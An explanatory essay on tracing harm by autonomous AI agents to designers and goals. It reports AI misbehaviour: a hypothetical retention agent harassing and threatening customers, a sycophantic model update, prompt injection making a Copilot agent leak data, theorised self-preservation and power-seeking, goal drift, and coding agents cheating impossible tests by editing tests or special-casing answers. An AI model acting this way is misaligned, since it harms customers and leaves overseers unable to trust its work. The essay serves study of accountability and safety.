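# Attributing harmful actions by autonomous agents to their designers and stated goals

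## What an autonomous agent is made of, and who shapes it

Attributing harm done by an autonomous agent means finding out whose agent it was, what it did, what goal it was pursuing, what made it act that way, and which people or organisations are accountable for the result. Here, an autonomous agent is a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal without anyone approving each step. Investigators of air crashes and industrial accidents have long traced failures back through a chain of causes, from the last mistake to the organisation that made it likely. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) propose applying that practice to AI.

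An ordinary computer program follows steps that a programmer wrote, so an investigator can usually find the line of code that caused the harm, but with an agent there may be no such line. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief on liability from Interface, describes agents as systems that plan and carry out a series of actions on a person's behalf, without anyone having programmed those steps in advance. The brief treats agency as a matter of degree. A system has more of it the more loosely people can state its goal, the wider the reach of its actions, and the better it adapts when circumstances change.

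*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company that sets up an agent to write to customers who may be about to leave, and tells it to reduce cancellations. The agent finds that making people feel guilty keeps more of them, and it escalates into harassment. Suppose it goes further and begins to send threats that nobody at the company wrote or approved. It tells a customer who wants to cancel that the company will pass her name to a debt collector, although she owes nothing.

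### The parts and how they run

Most of today's agents are built around a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text that takes in text and produces text. The model cannot send an email or delete a file on its own. It needs surrounding software, which engineers call scaffolding, and tools, which are other programs such as a browser, a mail account or a customer database. Permissions determine what the agent may do with each tool, such as whether it can send an email or only draft one. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives every time it runs. The task is the particular job the agent is given.

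These parts work in a loop, which OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes in its definitions. (OpenAI makes ChatGPT; the Spec is its public account of how its models should behave.) The scaffolding sends the model a list of messages, each labelled with its source, that contains the standing instructions, the request and everything that has happened so far. The model produces one more message. If that message names a tool, the scaffolding runs the tool, adds the result to the list and calls the model again. The loop stops when the model produces a message marked as the end of its turn. The retention agent might fetch a customer's record in one pass, draft an email in the next and send it in a third.

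So the threat reached the customer because the model produced the words, the scaffolding passed them on, and someone had given the agent an email account that it could use without sign-off. A fault in any part can do harm even when the goal is sound. Ezell and colleagues mention an agent with remote access to its user's computer that changed the system until the computer stopped working. They also describe a coding agent that leaves a bug in place because its scaffolding shows it only some of the error messages, and a support agent that gives generic advice whenever a limit on requests keeps it from seeing the order history.

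### The people around the agent

Several parties supply these parts. The developer trains the model. The vendor hosts it and logs its customers' calls to the model. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, do both jobs. The operator, here the subscription company, writes the standing instructions, picks the tools, runs the scaffolding and holds the account with the vendor. The user is anyone who makes requests of the agent, such as a customer who writes back to the retention agent. An outsider has no role in the arrangement but can place text where the agent will read it. OpenAI, however, uses "developer" for the customer who builds on its models, while Anthropic and Chocron and colleagues call that customer the operator.

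In practice, each role may be split further. Interface describes a "many hands" problem, in which one firm selects the training data, another trains the model, another adapts it, and others write the scaffolding and design the interface. Agents can also hand work to other agents run by other operators.

No party has a complete view of an agent's activity. In Chocron and colleagues' model, the vendor has a record of each call's input, output, time, session and account, but does not see the agent's tools or what it did in the outside world. The operator can see both the calls and the agent's tools and actions if it keeps records. The person affected sees only the agent's behaviour. If an operator runs a freely downloadable model on its own machines, there is no vendor and no outside log.

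### Where a goal can enter

The retention agent could have picked up a goal from any of five sources, including the instruction "Reduce cancellations," which everyone will look at first.

| Layer | In the retention case | Who controls it | Who can ordinarily read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring rule used in training | Ratings that favoured replies people liked | Developer | Developer |
| Published account of intended behaviour | The Model Spec, or Anthropic's constitution | Developer | Anyone |
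| Operator's standing instructions | "Reduce cancellations" | Operator | Operator, and the vendor in its logs |
| User's request | "Please cancel my subscription" | User | User, operator, vendor |
| Planted text | A command hidden in an email that the agent opens | Outsider | Whoever inspects the email, and the vendor in its logs |

The scoring rule comes first. In one common form of training, people or other models rate a model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model to make highly rated answers more likely. This reinforces whatever the raters favour, along with what the developer wanted. Ezell and colleagues give two known side effects. Users may reward answers that agree with them over correct ones, and rewarding a model for refusing malicious requests can lead it to refuse harmless ones. Every product built on the model inherits such tendencies, and the operators of those products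 never see the ratings.

The developer's published account, by contrast, states what training was supposed to achieve. OpenAI issued the current edition of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI organises the guidance around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. The core of the Spec is a ranking of instructions. In the 2025 edition, OpenAI put "root" rules, which nobody can override, at the top, followed by its own system-level rules, the operator's instructions, the user's instructions, and finally guidelines that context alone can displace. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two editions line by line in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found this order fundamentally unchanged.

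Under that ranking, the company's wish to keep customers outranks a customer's wish to be left alone, but not the root rules, whose purposes in both editions include keeping models from breaking the law. If the threats were unlawful, the agent departed from the Spec regardless of what the company had written. The new edition also changes the rules on side effects, which particularly affects agents. Mowshowitz notes that controlling side effects has dropped from a root rule to one that a user can explicitly set aside, while a new root rule requires the model to treat side effects as real, even when the task looks like a simulation or a test, unless explicitly instructed otherwise.

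Anthropic takes a different approach in the January 2026 text of *Claude's Constitution*. It prefers to give the model considerations to weigh, and keeps a short list of things Claude should never do. Anthropic's summary, *Claude's new constitution* (2026), names Anthropic, operators and end users as the parties whose instructions count. An investigator can often say plainly that an act broke a rule on a ranked list, but when the text asks for good judgement, the finding will more often be that the agent judged badly, which people can dispute for a long time. The investigator also needs to know which model was running, because the current *Claude's Constitution* covers Anthropic's general-access models and does not fully fit some specialised ones.

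Even a very short instruction from an operator can affect every conversation. In May 2025 someone changed the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, to direct a particular answer on a political topic. Grok then brought up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, as Ezell and colleagues recount. Users' requests more often fail because they are vague. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "clean up my desktop" and loses all the files on it.

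The last layer is text that an outsider plants. Everything the model reads arrives as text in the same list of messages, so the model may act on a sentence in a web page or an email that looks like an instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Ezell and colleagues cite testers who emailed hidden instructions to a Microsoft 365 Copilot agent and got it to reveal sensitive information without the user's knowledge. OpenAI gives text from tools and quoted material no authority by default. But agents often have to follow what they read, such as the setup steps in a software manual. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the October 2025 edition allows a model in some cases to treat tool output as carrying implicit authority, when this fits what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects, which the model has to judge as it works.

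### Stated, rewarded and pursued

Because an agent can be shaped at so many points, "the agent's goal" can mean at least three things. The stated goal is what someone told the agent to achieve. The rewarded goal is whatever the scoring rule actually favoured. The goal the agent acts on is the unwritten one that best explains its behaviour.

An update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, shows that a developer's stated aim can differ from what training rewards and how the model behaves. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists avoiding sycophancy, meaning flattery and undue agreement, among the defaults the company wants in its models. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o trained with several changes, including greater use of user feedback. This made approval part of what training rewarded, and people tend to approve of answers that agree with them. The new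 version was, in OpenAI's words, "overly flattering or agreeable", behaving as if its aim were approval rather than the honest help OpenAI said it wanted.

That account is uncertain. Ezell and colleagues stress that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, which had every training record. OpenAI hypothesized that changes which had each looked beneficial alone may have combined to make the model too flattering. GPT-4o was answering questions in a chat window, where a flattering reply is mostly a nuisance. The same tendency could do more harm in an agent with an email account and a target to meet.

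Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the constitution, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI says the same about its own models and the newest Spec. In March 2026 OpenAI gave four reasons for the gap: training may lag behind a revised text; it can accidentally teach something contrary to the text; it cannot cover every situation that comes up in use; and a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently when circumstances change. The fourth is the most difficult for an investigator, because a model with a clean test record could still have a disposition that nobody wanted.

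### What an investigator has to find out

The customer who received the threatening email first wants to know whose agent sent it. The company's name at the bottom of the message proves little, since a fraudster can type one, and nothing in the text identifies the vendor or the account. Investigators may learn a good deal about an agent's actions before they learn whose agent it was. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was reconstructing a July 2026 break-in before anyone had connected the intruding agents to a test at OpenAI.

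Suppose the vendor finds the account, and it does belong to the subscription company. The vendor's log contains only the text of the threat and the model's request to send it. Investigators would have to check the company's own records and its mail server's to find out whether the email went out and whether the company's software altered it on the way.

Even if those records are complete and show that the agent threatened every customer who mentioned cancelling, they do not establish the agent's goal. It may have been trying to keep customers, to close conversations quickly (if the system prompt also included that instruction), or to follow a command that someone had planted in an email. The threats would read much the same in all three cases, though the agent would act differently afterwards.

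Even if the retention agent was trying to keep customers, we still need to explain why it chose threats. Ezell and colleagues sort possible causes into system factors, which stay the same from one use to the next (training, system prompt, scaffolding); contextual factors, such as the task, the tools and the information available; and cognitive errors, which are flaws in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted. Cognitive errors are the most immediate cause of the harm, but the other factors give rise to them. For the retention agent, possible causes could include a trained tendency to press people, an instruction that set a target but no limits, and a broken discount tool that left persuasion as the only option. More than one may have contributed. They concede that their categories overlap, and advise choosing whichever one best points to a repair. This is sensible for engineers,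 but a court has a different question to answer.

Knowing what caused a harm does not settle who is responsible for it. Chocron and colleagues class the retention case as unintentional harm because the operator did not seek it, but they leave open whether the operator bears responsibility. Interface frames the question as one of care, asking whether the person instructing the agent should have written a better instruction or the developer should have built a system that could cope with a vague one. If the threats arose because the company gave a bare sales target to a model that the developer's training had left too eager to persuade, both contributed, and quite possibly neither the target nor the eagerness would have produced a threat alone.

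## How far a stated goal predicts what an agent will do

The subscription company knew the goal it had given the retention agent. Whether anyone could have predicted the threats from that goal depends on what kind of system the agent is and what else that person knows.

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. Someone who knows the program can predict from its design, following the instructions step by step to the move the machine will make if nothing breaks. An opponent can also predict from the machine's purpose, working out the best move given the rules and aims of chess and expecting the machine to play it. People mostly reserve the third method, predicting from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature, for breakdowns. By 1971 the best chess programs were already too complex for even their designers to predict from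 design, so an opponent did better by treating the computer as a rational player.

According to Dennett, predicting what a system will do from its purpose also requires knowing its constraints and the information it has, including any misinformation, and assuming that it is good at finding the best action. He called such predictions "very precarious". There may be no single best action, or the person predicting may be worse at finding it than the machine is. Predictions from purpose can fail when a part malfunctions, as predictions from design do, but they can also fail when every part works as intended and the design itself is poor.

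### Rules, planners and learned models

Suppose the company had built its retention system as a plain script. When a customer asks to cancel, the script offers 20 per cent off, and if she declines, it closes the account. Anyone who reads the code can predict what it will do with every request, including those it handles badly, such as offering a discount to a man who wants to close his dead mother's account. Knowing why the company wrote the script adds almost nothing to the prediction, because it would send the same messages whether the company wanted to keep customers or merely to look generous.

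A planner's designers give it a way of scoring outcomes, a range of possible actions and a model of what each action is likely to bring about. The planner then searches for the action with the highest expected score. The code describes how it searches but not which action it will choose, much as the rules of chess do not give the best move. Predictions of what a planner will do therefore rely mostly on its goal.

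The code and the stated goal are less informative for a learned model than for a hand-written program. A language model's code is mostly arithmetic, and it would be the same if the model had learned to be rude. The difference would be in the very large set of numbers that training adjusts, which nobody can read as a list of rules. The best evidence for predicting what the model will do is how it has behaved in similar situations and what its training rewarded. Both become less reliable the more a new situation differs from those the developer tested.

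A language-model agent has elements of a rule-following system, a learned system and a planner. Its scaffolding follows rules, so if the model issues a command to send an email and has permission, we can be fairly sure that the email will go out. The content of the email depends on the model's learned behaviour. When the model considers several courses of action before picking one, it behaves somewhat like a planner, so it is reasonable to ask what a planner with the same goal would do.

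### What the goal leaves out

The standard rule for a planner comes from decision theory. It chooses the action a that maximises

Σ P(outcome | a) × U(outcome)

where the sum runs over all the possible outcomes. P(outcome | a) is the probability that the planner assigns to an outcome if it takes action a, and U(outcome) is the utility, or score, of that outcome. An outcome worth 100 points with one chance in four adds 25 to the action's total.

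Take 100 customers who want to leave, and some invented figures. On average, offering a discount keeps 30 of them and brings 2 complaints. Obstructing cancellation, say by sending people from one form to another, keeps 60 and brings 40 complaints. If the goal is simply to reduce cancellations, obstruction wins by 60 to 30 and the complaints make no difference. Now let a kept customer be worth one point and let each complaint cost c points. The planner obstructs as long as

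60 − 40c > 30 − 2c

which simplifies to 38c < 30, so it obstructs while c is below about 0.79. A complaint has to count for roughly four-fifths of a customer before the planner switches to discounts.

The goal "Reduce cancellations" gives no weight to complaints. The people who wrote it presumably did mind complaints, and a sensible new employee would guess that. A language model may guess it too, because it has learned from a great deal of human writing, but then its restraint comes from training and not from the stated goal.

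Even when c is known, the agent's mistaken beliefs can make the prediction wrong. Suppose the company sets c at 1, so that on the true figures a discount scores 28 and obstruction scores 20. If the agent believes that obstruction brings only 10 complaints, it will score obstruction at 50 and obstruct. Someone who knew the goal and the true figures, but not the agent's mistake, would have predicted discounts.

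The agent may also find an action that its designers never listed. Say that threats keep 80 customers and bring 60 complaints:

| Action | Kept | Complaints | Score at c = 0 | Score at c = 0.8 | Score at c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discount | 30 | 2 | 30 | 28.4 | 28 |
| Obstruction | 60 | 40 | 60 | 28 | 20 |
| Threats | 80 | 60 | 80 | 32 | 20 |

A company that had considered only discounts and obstruction could set the penalty at 0.8, expect the agent to choose discounts by a narrow margin, and find that it chose threats instead. The more actions an agent can think of, the more likely it is that one of them will score well even though the company would hate it. This is how specification gaming (meeting the letter of a goal while defeating its purpose) arises.

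Most language-model agents do not calculate such sums, and the rule at best approximates what they do. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses the rule to study AI agents but calls it a substantive assumption. He also doubts a common defence of it, that any sufficiently optimised agent must end up behaving as the rule requires.

### Steps that many goals share

Some of an agent's actions may be predictable even when nobody knows its goal, because certain steps are useful for almost any goal. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, guard their goals against modification and acquire resources, unless something explicitly counteracted those tendencies. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) illustrates the argument with a chess robot that scores only by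 winning games against good players. The robot can't win games while it is switched off, and more computing power would probably help it win more, so it has a reason to stay on and acquire computers, although its designers mentioned neither.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) proposed the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate aims would make success more likely for many different final goals, in many circumstances, and so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His list includes survival, keeping one's present goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. Even a modest goal can lead an agent to pursue such aims. For example, an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips can always use more resources to recount them, as long as doing so doesn't interfere with anything else it cares about.

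Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) expressed the idea mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their agent moves among a finite number of states and collects a reward that depends on which state it is in. It follows an optimal policy, a rule for choosing moves that earns at least as much reward as any other rule. The paper examines how such agents behave across every way of rearranging the rewards among the states.

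Suppose an agent will end up permanently in one of three states: switched off, in room A, or in room B. The states carry rewards of 3, 2 and 1 in some order. Being switched off gets the highest reward in only two of the six possible orders. In the other four, the agent does best by avoiding shutdown. With a thousand rooms, shutdown would get the highest reward in one case out of 1,001.

The theorems cover much more complicated environments. Roughly, if one choice leaves open a copy of every option that another does, and perhaps others, then at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour the first choice as the second. Turner and colleagues define a state's power as the average reward an optimal agent could go on to collect from it, across many possible reward schemes. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can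 settle in either of two places has a power of 2/3, the average value of the higher of two random draws. They also apply the result to Pac-Man. If we keep the ghosts and the maze but vary what earns points, most schemes still make it best not to die at once, because death leads to a single final screen while staying alive keeps thousands of possibilities open.

These proofs assume an agent that behaves optimally and can observe its whole environment. Turner and colleagues accept that even superhuman learned systems rarely behave optimally, but they expect the main conclusions to carry over, and later theorems extend them to several kinds of suboptimal agent. A more serious limitation is that "most" gives every rearrangement of the rewards equal weight, while developers usually try to specify good rewards, as Turner and colleagues also acknowledge.

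Critics have mostly attacked the inference from what would be useful to an agent to what the agent will do. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) says that money would help him with many of his goals, but that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, imagines an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to hoard resources or improve its own reasoning would only delay the delivery.

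Thorstad also objects to the theorem itself. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave, where it only counts sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, most rearrangements of the rewards favour going in. If agents would in fact go in, Dreamland is an easy fix for the shutdown problem. If a sophisticated agent would instead see that these states are much the same and value them alike, then counting states was never a good guide to behaviour. He adds that rearranging an agent's rewards shows what other possible agents would do, while this agent acts on the values it has. That seems right for an investigator with one particular agent to explain, though the theorem might still be a reason for caution about a large number of agents whose goals nobody has checked.

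Gallow finds that if an agent's goals are random, it is more likely to favour only three kinds of choice: those that leave less to chance, those that preserve its present desires, and those that give it more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival or gathering resources. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, since accepted by *Philosophical Studies*, disputes the bias towards preserving desires, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

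Tarsney is more sympathetic to the argument that agents with different goals will tend to seek power. He proves that power, understood as the ability to bring about a wider range of outcomes, is a shared intermediate aim in several precise senses, but also that no such measure of power can rank every pair of options. An agent that is happy with nearly any outcome wants the power to prevent a few disasters, while one that is hard to please wants the power to bring about a few rare successes, so the two may choose differently in the same situation. In such cases, the argument predicts nothing without some information about the goal. He thinks the argument is more useful for an agent with a good chance of nearly absolute power than for one that has to live among rivals, where seeking power is risky and rules out other things it might want.

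The operator of something like the retention agent should therefore expect only that it might try to get more access or keep itself running, particularly if doing so takes little effort and nothing in its instructions or training discourages it. These steps are useful for so many goals that they are poor evidence of which goal the agent had. If the retention agent tried to get an administrator's password, for example, that would not show which of the possible goals lay behind its threats. Knowing that an agent will seek resources is also not enough to predict how it will do so, and Bostrom warns that it may find ways that would not readily occur to us.

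### How steadily agents pursue a goal

The arguments so far are based on the assumption that an agent pursues its goal consistently. In tests published in 2025 and early 2026, language-model agents often did not.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use the abilities it has towards the goal in its prompt. They calculate it as

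(actual performance − random performance) ÷ (performance with full use of its abilities − random performance)

so that 0 is no better than chance and 1 is full use of its abilities. In one task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks, after measuring the blocks with an unreliable ruler that it can use as often as it likes. A separate test shows how well it measures when it has nothing else to do. Say that random picking gives a 15 cm tower, the model's measuring skill ought to give 19 cm, and it actually builds one of 17 cm. It scores 0.5.

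Most of the eight models tested fell short of 1. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was the first step of a larger job than when it was the whole job. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but went ahead after measuring each once. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

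A low score does not prove that a model lacks goals. Everitt and colleagues point out that they measure only pursuit of the goal in the prompt, and that a developer may have trained the model to keep its answers short or to finish promptly. A model that lacks ability can also appear to lack goals. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore tests an agent's abilities first, then compares its actions with an optimal policy as the environment changes. The agent coped with changes that left the task equally hard, but was sensitive to difficulty and to irrelevant cues that resembled goals.

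An agent can also start on the right goal and move away from it, which researchers call goal drift. Arike and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, measured this in records of more than 100,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. All the agents they tested tended to drift more when a long task required them to adapt and when messages pushed them away from the goal. The agents seemed to drift partly because, as the record grew, they became more inclined to continue whatever pattern it contained.

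In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in the same stock-trading simulation. The agent is instructed to maximise profit for a fictional hedge fund, but is under pressure from news and messages to favour low-emission companies. The two aims are incompatible in the simulation, so drift can be measured from the portfolio, on a scale from 0 (all the money is in stocks that fit the instructions) to 1 (all of it is in the others). Over 30 steps, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini stayed at 0, apart from minor fluctuations.

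Menon and colleagues then had the newer models take over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. Models that reason before they act did better, although the reasoning versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash often identified the right goal but failed to pursue it effectively. When the instructions called for a switch from low emissions to profit partway through the test, several models put new money into profitable stocks but kept their old environmental holdings. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift across the takeover experiments.

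A model's own earlier actions can have the same effect on it as another model's. When the researchers rewrote the system prompt after 15 steps, changing the goal from profit to low emissions, Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal. The reasoning version of Claude usually switched. An agent's current instructions are therefore not enough to predict what it will do. If a cheaper model has been bullying customers, a retention agent that takes over its conversations might continue to bully them, even if it would follow the same instructions politely in a new conversation.

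More explicit instructions helped in some cases. GPT-5-mini kept to its goal reliably only when the prompt said that the whole budget, including stocks it already held, had to serve that goal. A model's obedience to its operator did not reliably predict whether it would resist drift. Menon and colleagues put one goal in the system prompt and the opposite goal in a user message. Qwen3-235B obeyed the system prompt more often than any model except GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini, but it was among the models that picked up drift from others. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually followed the user instead, but resisted drift better than Qwen in several settings.

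The experiments were small, with ten runs of each in the trading simulation and five in a second simulation, where agents set the order of patients in an emergency room. The effect of taking over another agent's record varied widely between the two simulations, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking of models may not hold for long. The more worrying result for an operator is that most of these models had passed the plain 30-step test.

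## Whether rigid goal-driven designs fail in predictable but brittle ways

According to a common view, goal-driven machines do exactly what their designers built them to do, so their failures are predictable, and a small change in their surroundings is often enough to cause one. Parts of this view may be true of only some designs. A design can have rigid rules, like a retention script that offers everyone the same discount, or a rigid goal, like a planner that will use any available means to raise one score. A failure can be predictable in kind, if someone could have foreseen that sort of failure, or in the particular instance, if someone could have foreseen what the system would do in that exact situation. A design is brittle if its behaviour turns from harmless to harmful when the situation differs slightly from what its designers assumed.

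Designers are easier to blame for a failure they could have predicted from the design than for one that nobody could have found without running the system, although the law has its own tests of what is foreseeable.

### Fixed rules: the Uber test car

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An automated driving system was controlling the car, with a safety driver behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents but does not assign blame, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), shows that the system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact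 but never classified her as a pedestrian.

The system labelled each object and used fixed rules to predict its path from that label. It generally predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along it. It treated anything labelled "other" as stationary. It did not assign pedestrians away from a crossing the goal of crossing, although it might predict this from a person's movement if the label stayed "pedestrian". Whenever an object's label changed, the system stopped using its earlier positions.

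| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
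| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the system relabelled the woman, it discarded the evidence that she was moving across the road. It recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, and a second set of rules then applied. If avoiding a collision required harder braking than Uber's limits allowed, the system delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and the safety driver had a chance to take over. It did not alert the driver when the delay began. Uber had added the delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. After the delay, the rules allowed hard braking only if it would prevent the collision altogether. By then hard braking would not have prevented it, so the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

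Anyone with the code could have worked out exactly how the car would respond to that sequence of labels. The sequence itself was harder to predict, but the NTSB points out that identifying objects is difficult for any automated driving system and that Uber should have planned for mistakes. Uber also knew that people cross roads outside crosswalks. Its fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, its safety drivers had occasionally met such pedestrians, and their training covered such encounters.

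The design was brittle, but the crash probably required two departures from its assumptions. The system might have coped with a jaywalker it consistently recognised as a pedestrian, but it had no good response to one whose label kept changing. Uber later changed the system to remember an object's earlier positions, allow for jaywalking and no longer delay braking. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision. The simulation changed several rules at once, so it did not isolate the effect of each.

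The NTSB nevertheless gave the safety driver's inattention as the probable cause. She was streaming a video on her phone and spent about a third of the trip looking down. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. The NTSB found that Uber contributed to the crash through inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of its safety drivers, and too little protection against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that rarely fails. Other contributing factors were the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

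Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid radar interference, and about five months before the crash it had cut the crew from two people to one. Uber could have foreseen that its rules would mishandle some pedestrians and that a lone driver would sometimes not be watching, but it could not have known when both would happen at once.

### Fixed scoring rules: the boat race

Designers can also set a score and let the agent find its own way to earn it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* describes a 2016 experiment in which an agent played CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The agent was trained by reinforcement learning, a process of trial and error guided by a score. Most people take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course and does not directly reward progress round it.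 OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly.

As an invented example, suppose the course has 20 targets worth 10 points each, and the race ends at the finish line. An agent that hits every target and finishes gets 200 points. If three targets in the lagoon keep reappearing, an agent that circles them earns 30 points per lap, so it beats that score after seven laps. With a 100-point bonus for finishing, it would need eleven laps.

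In a discussion of specification gaming, Google DeepMind (2020) treats the targets as a case of reward shaping, in which designers give an agent small rewards along the way because a single reward at the end is hard to learn from. Such rewards can change which behaviour scores best unless they are "potential-based". Put simply, that means giving each position s a value Φ(s) and paying the agent

Φ(new position) − Φ(old position)

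for each move. The agent gains points by moving up the scale and loses them by moving down. Over a full circle the gains and losses cancel out, so circling earns nothing.

A designer could have predicted this kind of failure on paper by working out how many points a boat could earn without finishing. The particular lagoon would have been harder to predict, but anyone who watched the trained agent play would have seen the problem. The scoring rule was brittle because it matched the designers' purpose only on courses where no loop earned more points than racing. "Brittle" is a poor description of the agent, which went in circles in the same game it had trained on. The designers can be criticized for not checking the rule, because the defect could have been found before release.

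### Learned goals: the coin at the end of the level

An agent can also fail when the scoring rule is right. The main example in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) is CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and during training it was always at the far right, next to a wall. The researchers then tested the agents on levels where the coin could be anywhere they could reach. The agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

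The training had rewarded getting the coin, but the agents had apparently learned to move right. Pursuing either goal earned full reward as long as the coin stayed at the end. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. The agent keeps its skills in a new setting but scores badly because it seems to be pursuing something other than the reward it was trained on. They warn that this could be more dangerous than incompetence, since a capable agent can use its skills to cause very bad outcomes.

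Counting coins alone can hide the problem. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way got the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. An agent running to the right will often hit a coin that happens to be in its way, and the trained agent's small advantage may only mean that it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

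Making the training levels more varied helped. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels made agents much more likely to pursue it. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents that trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find it anywhere in the level.

A designer who noticed that the coin never moved could have predicted that the agent might learn the wrong goal, and could easily have tested for it. Predicting which wrong goal it would learn is harder. In one of Langosco and colleagues' maze experiments, an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of runs, excluding those in which it had to cross the line to get there. The designers could have known beforehand that the test would separate colour from shape,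 but they couldn't have told from the training reward which the agent would follow. A simple game has only a few such coincidences to check. A customer-service agent's training could contain thousands, and its developer can't reasonably be expected to list them all, but can test the agent in settings that differ from its training.

### Language-model agents and impossible tasks

Language-model agents often have a measurable target, such as passing a set of software tests, and many ways to reach it. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often they cheat, using existing programming tasks altered so that no correct solution can pass the tests. Its "one-off" versions change one expected answer, for example from 2 to 3, and its "conflicting" versions add a test that contradicts another. Agents are instructed to follow the written specification, leave the tests alone,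 and stop and explain if a test is wrong, so any pass counts as cheating.

GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the one-off tasks based on repairs to real software, but only 2.9 per cent of those based on short programming puzzles. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised a test and returned the expected answer, counted the test's calls to a function so that it could return a different answer the second time, or redefined "equals" so that a comparison was always true. The exact rates for the repair tasks are somewhat uncertain because the benchmark's own changes broke some of the test files. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) left out 54 of 348 one-off tasks and 66 of 348 conflicting ones for this reason when it reused them.

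Newer models have done better in some tests, but not consistently. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 21.7 per cent of impossible puzzles, the stronger Opus 5.5 on 2.8 per cent and the smaller Haiku 5.5 on 1.7 per cent. Capability alone would not have predicted this order. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) concludes that recent Claude models no longer have the problems users reported with earlier ones, but the only Claude model it tested was Opus 4.8, and Ghosh's result for Sonnet makes that conclusion too broad.

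*The Troy Moment* (Zhang, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash on seven impossible software repairs. None of them edited the protected test file by default, or after reading that another agent had done so. When given a forged message granting permission, Sol edited the file in two of seven runs in one set-up and Gemini in one of five in another. These samples are small. An agent that cheated a third of the time would still have about a 6 per cent chance of producing seven clean runs in a row. Zhang also counted only edits to the test file, so the zeros do not rule out other kinds of cheating.

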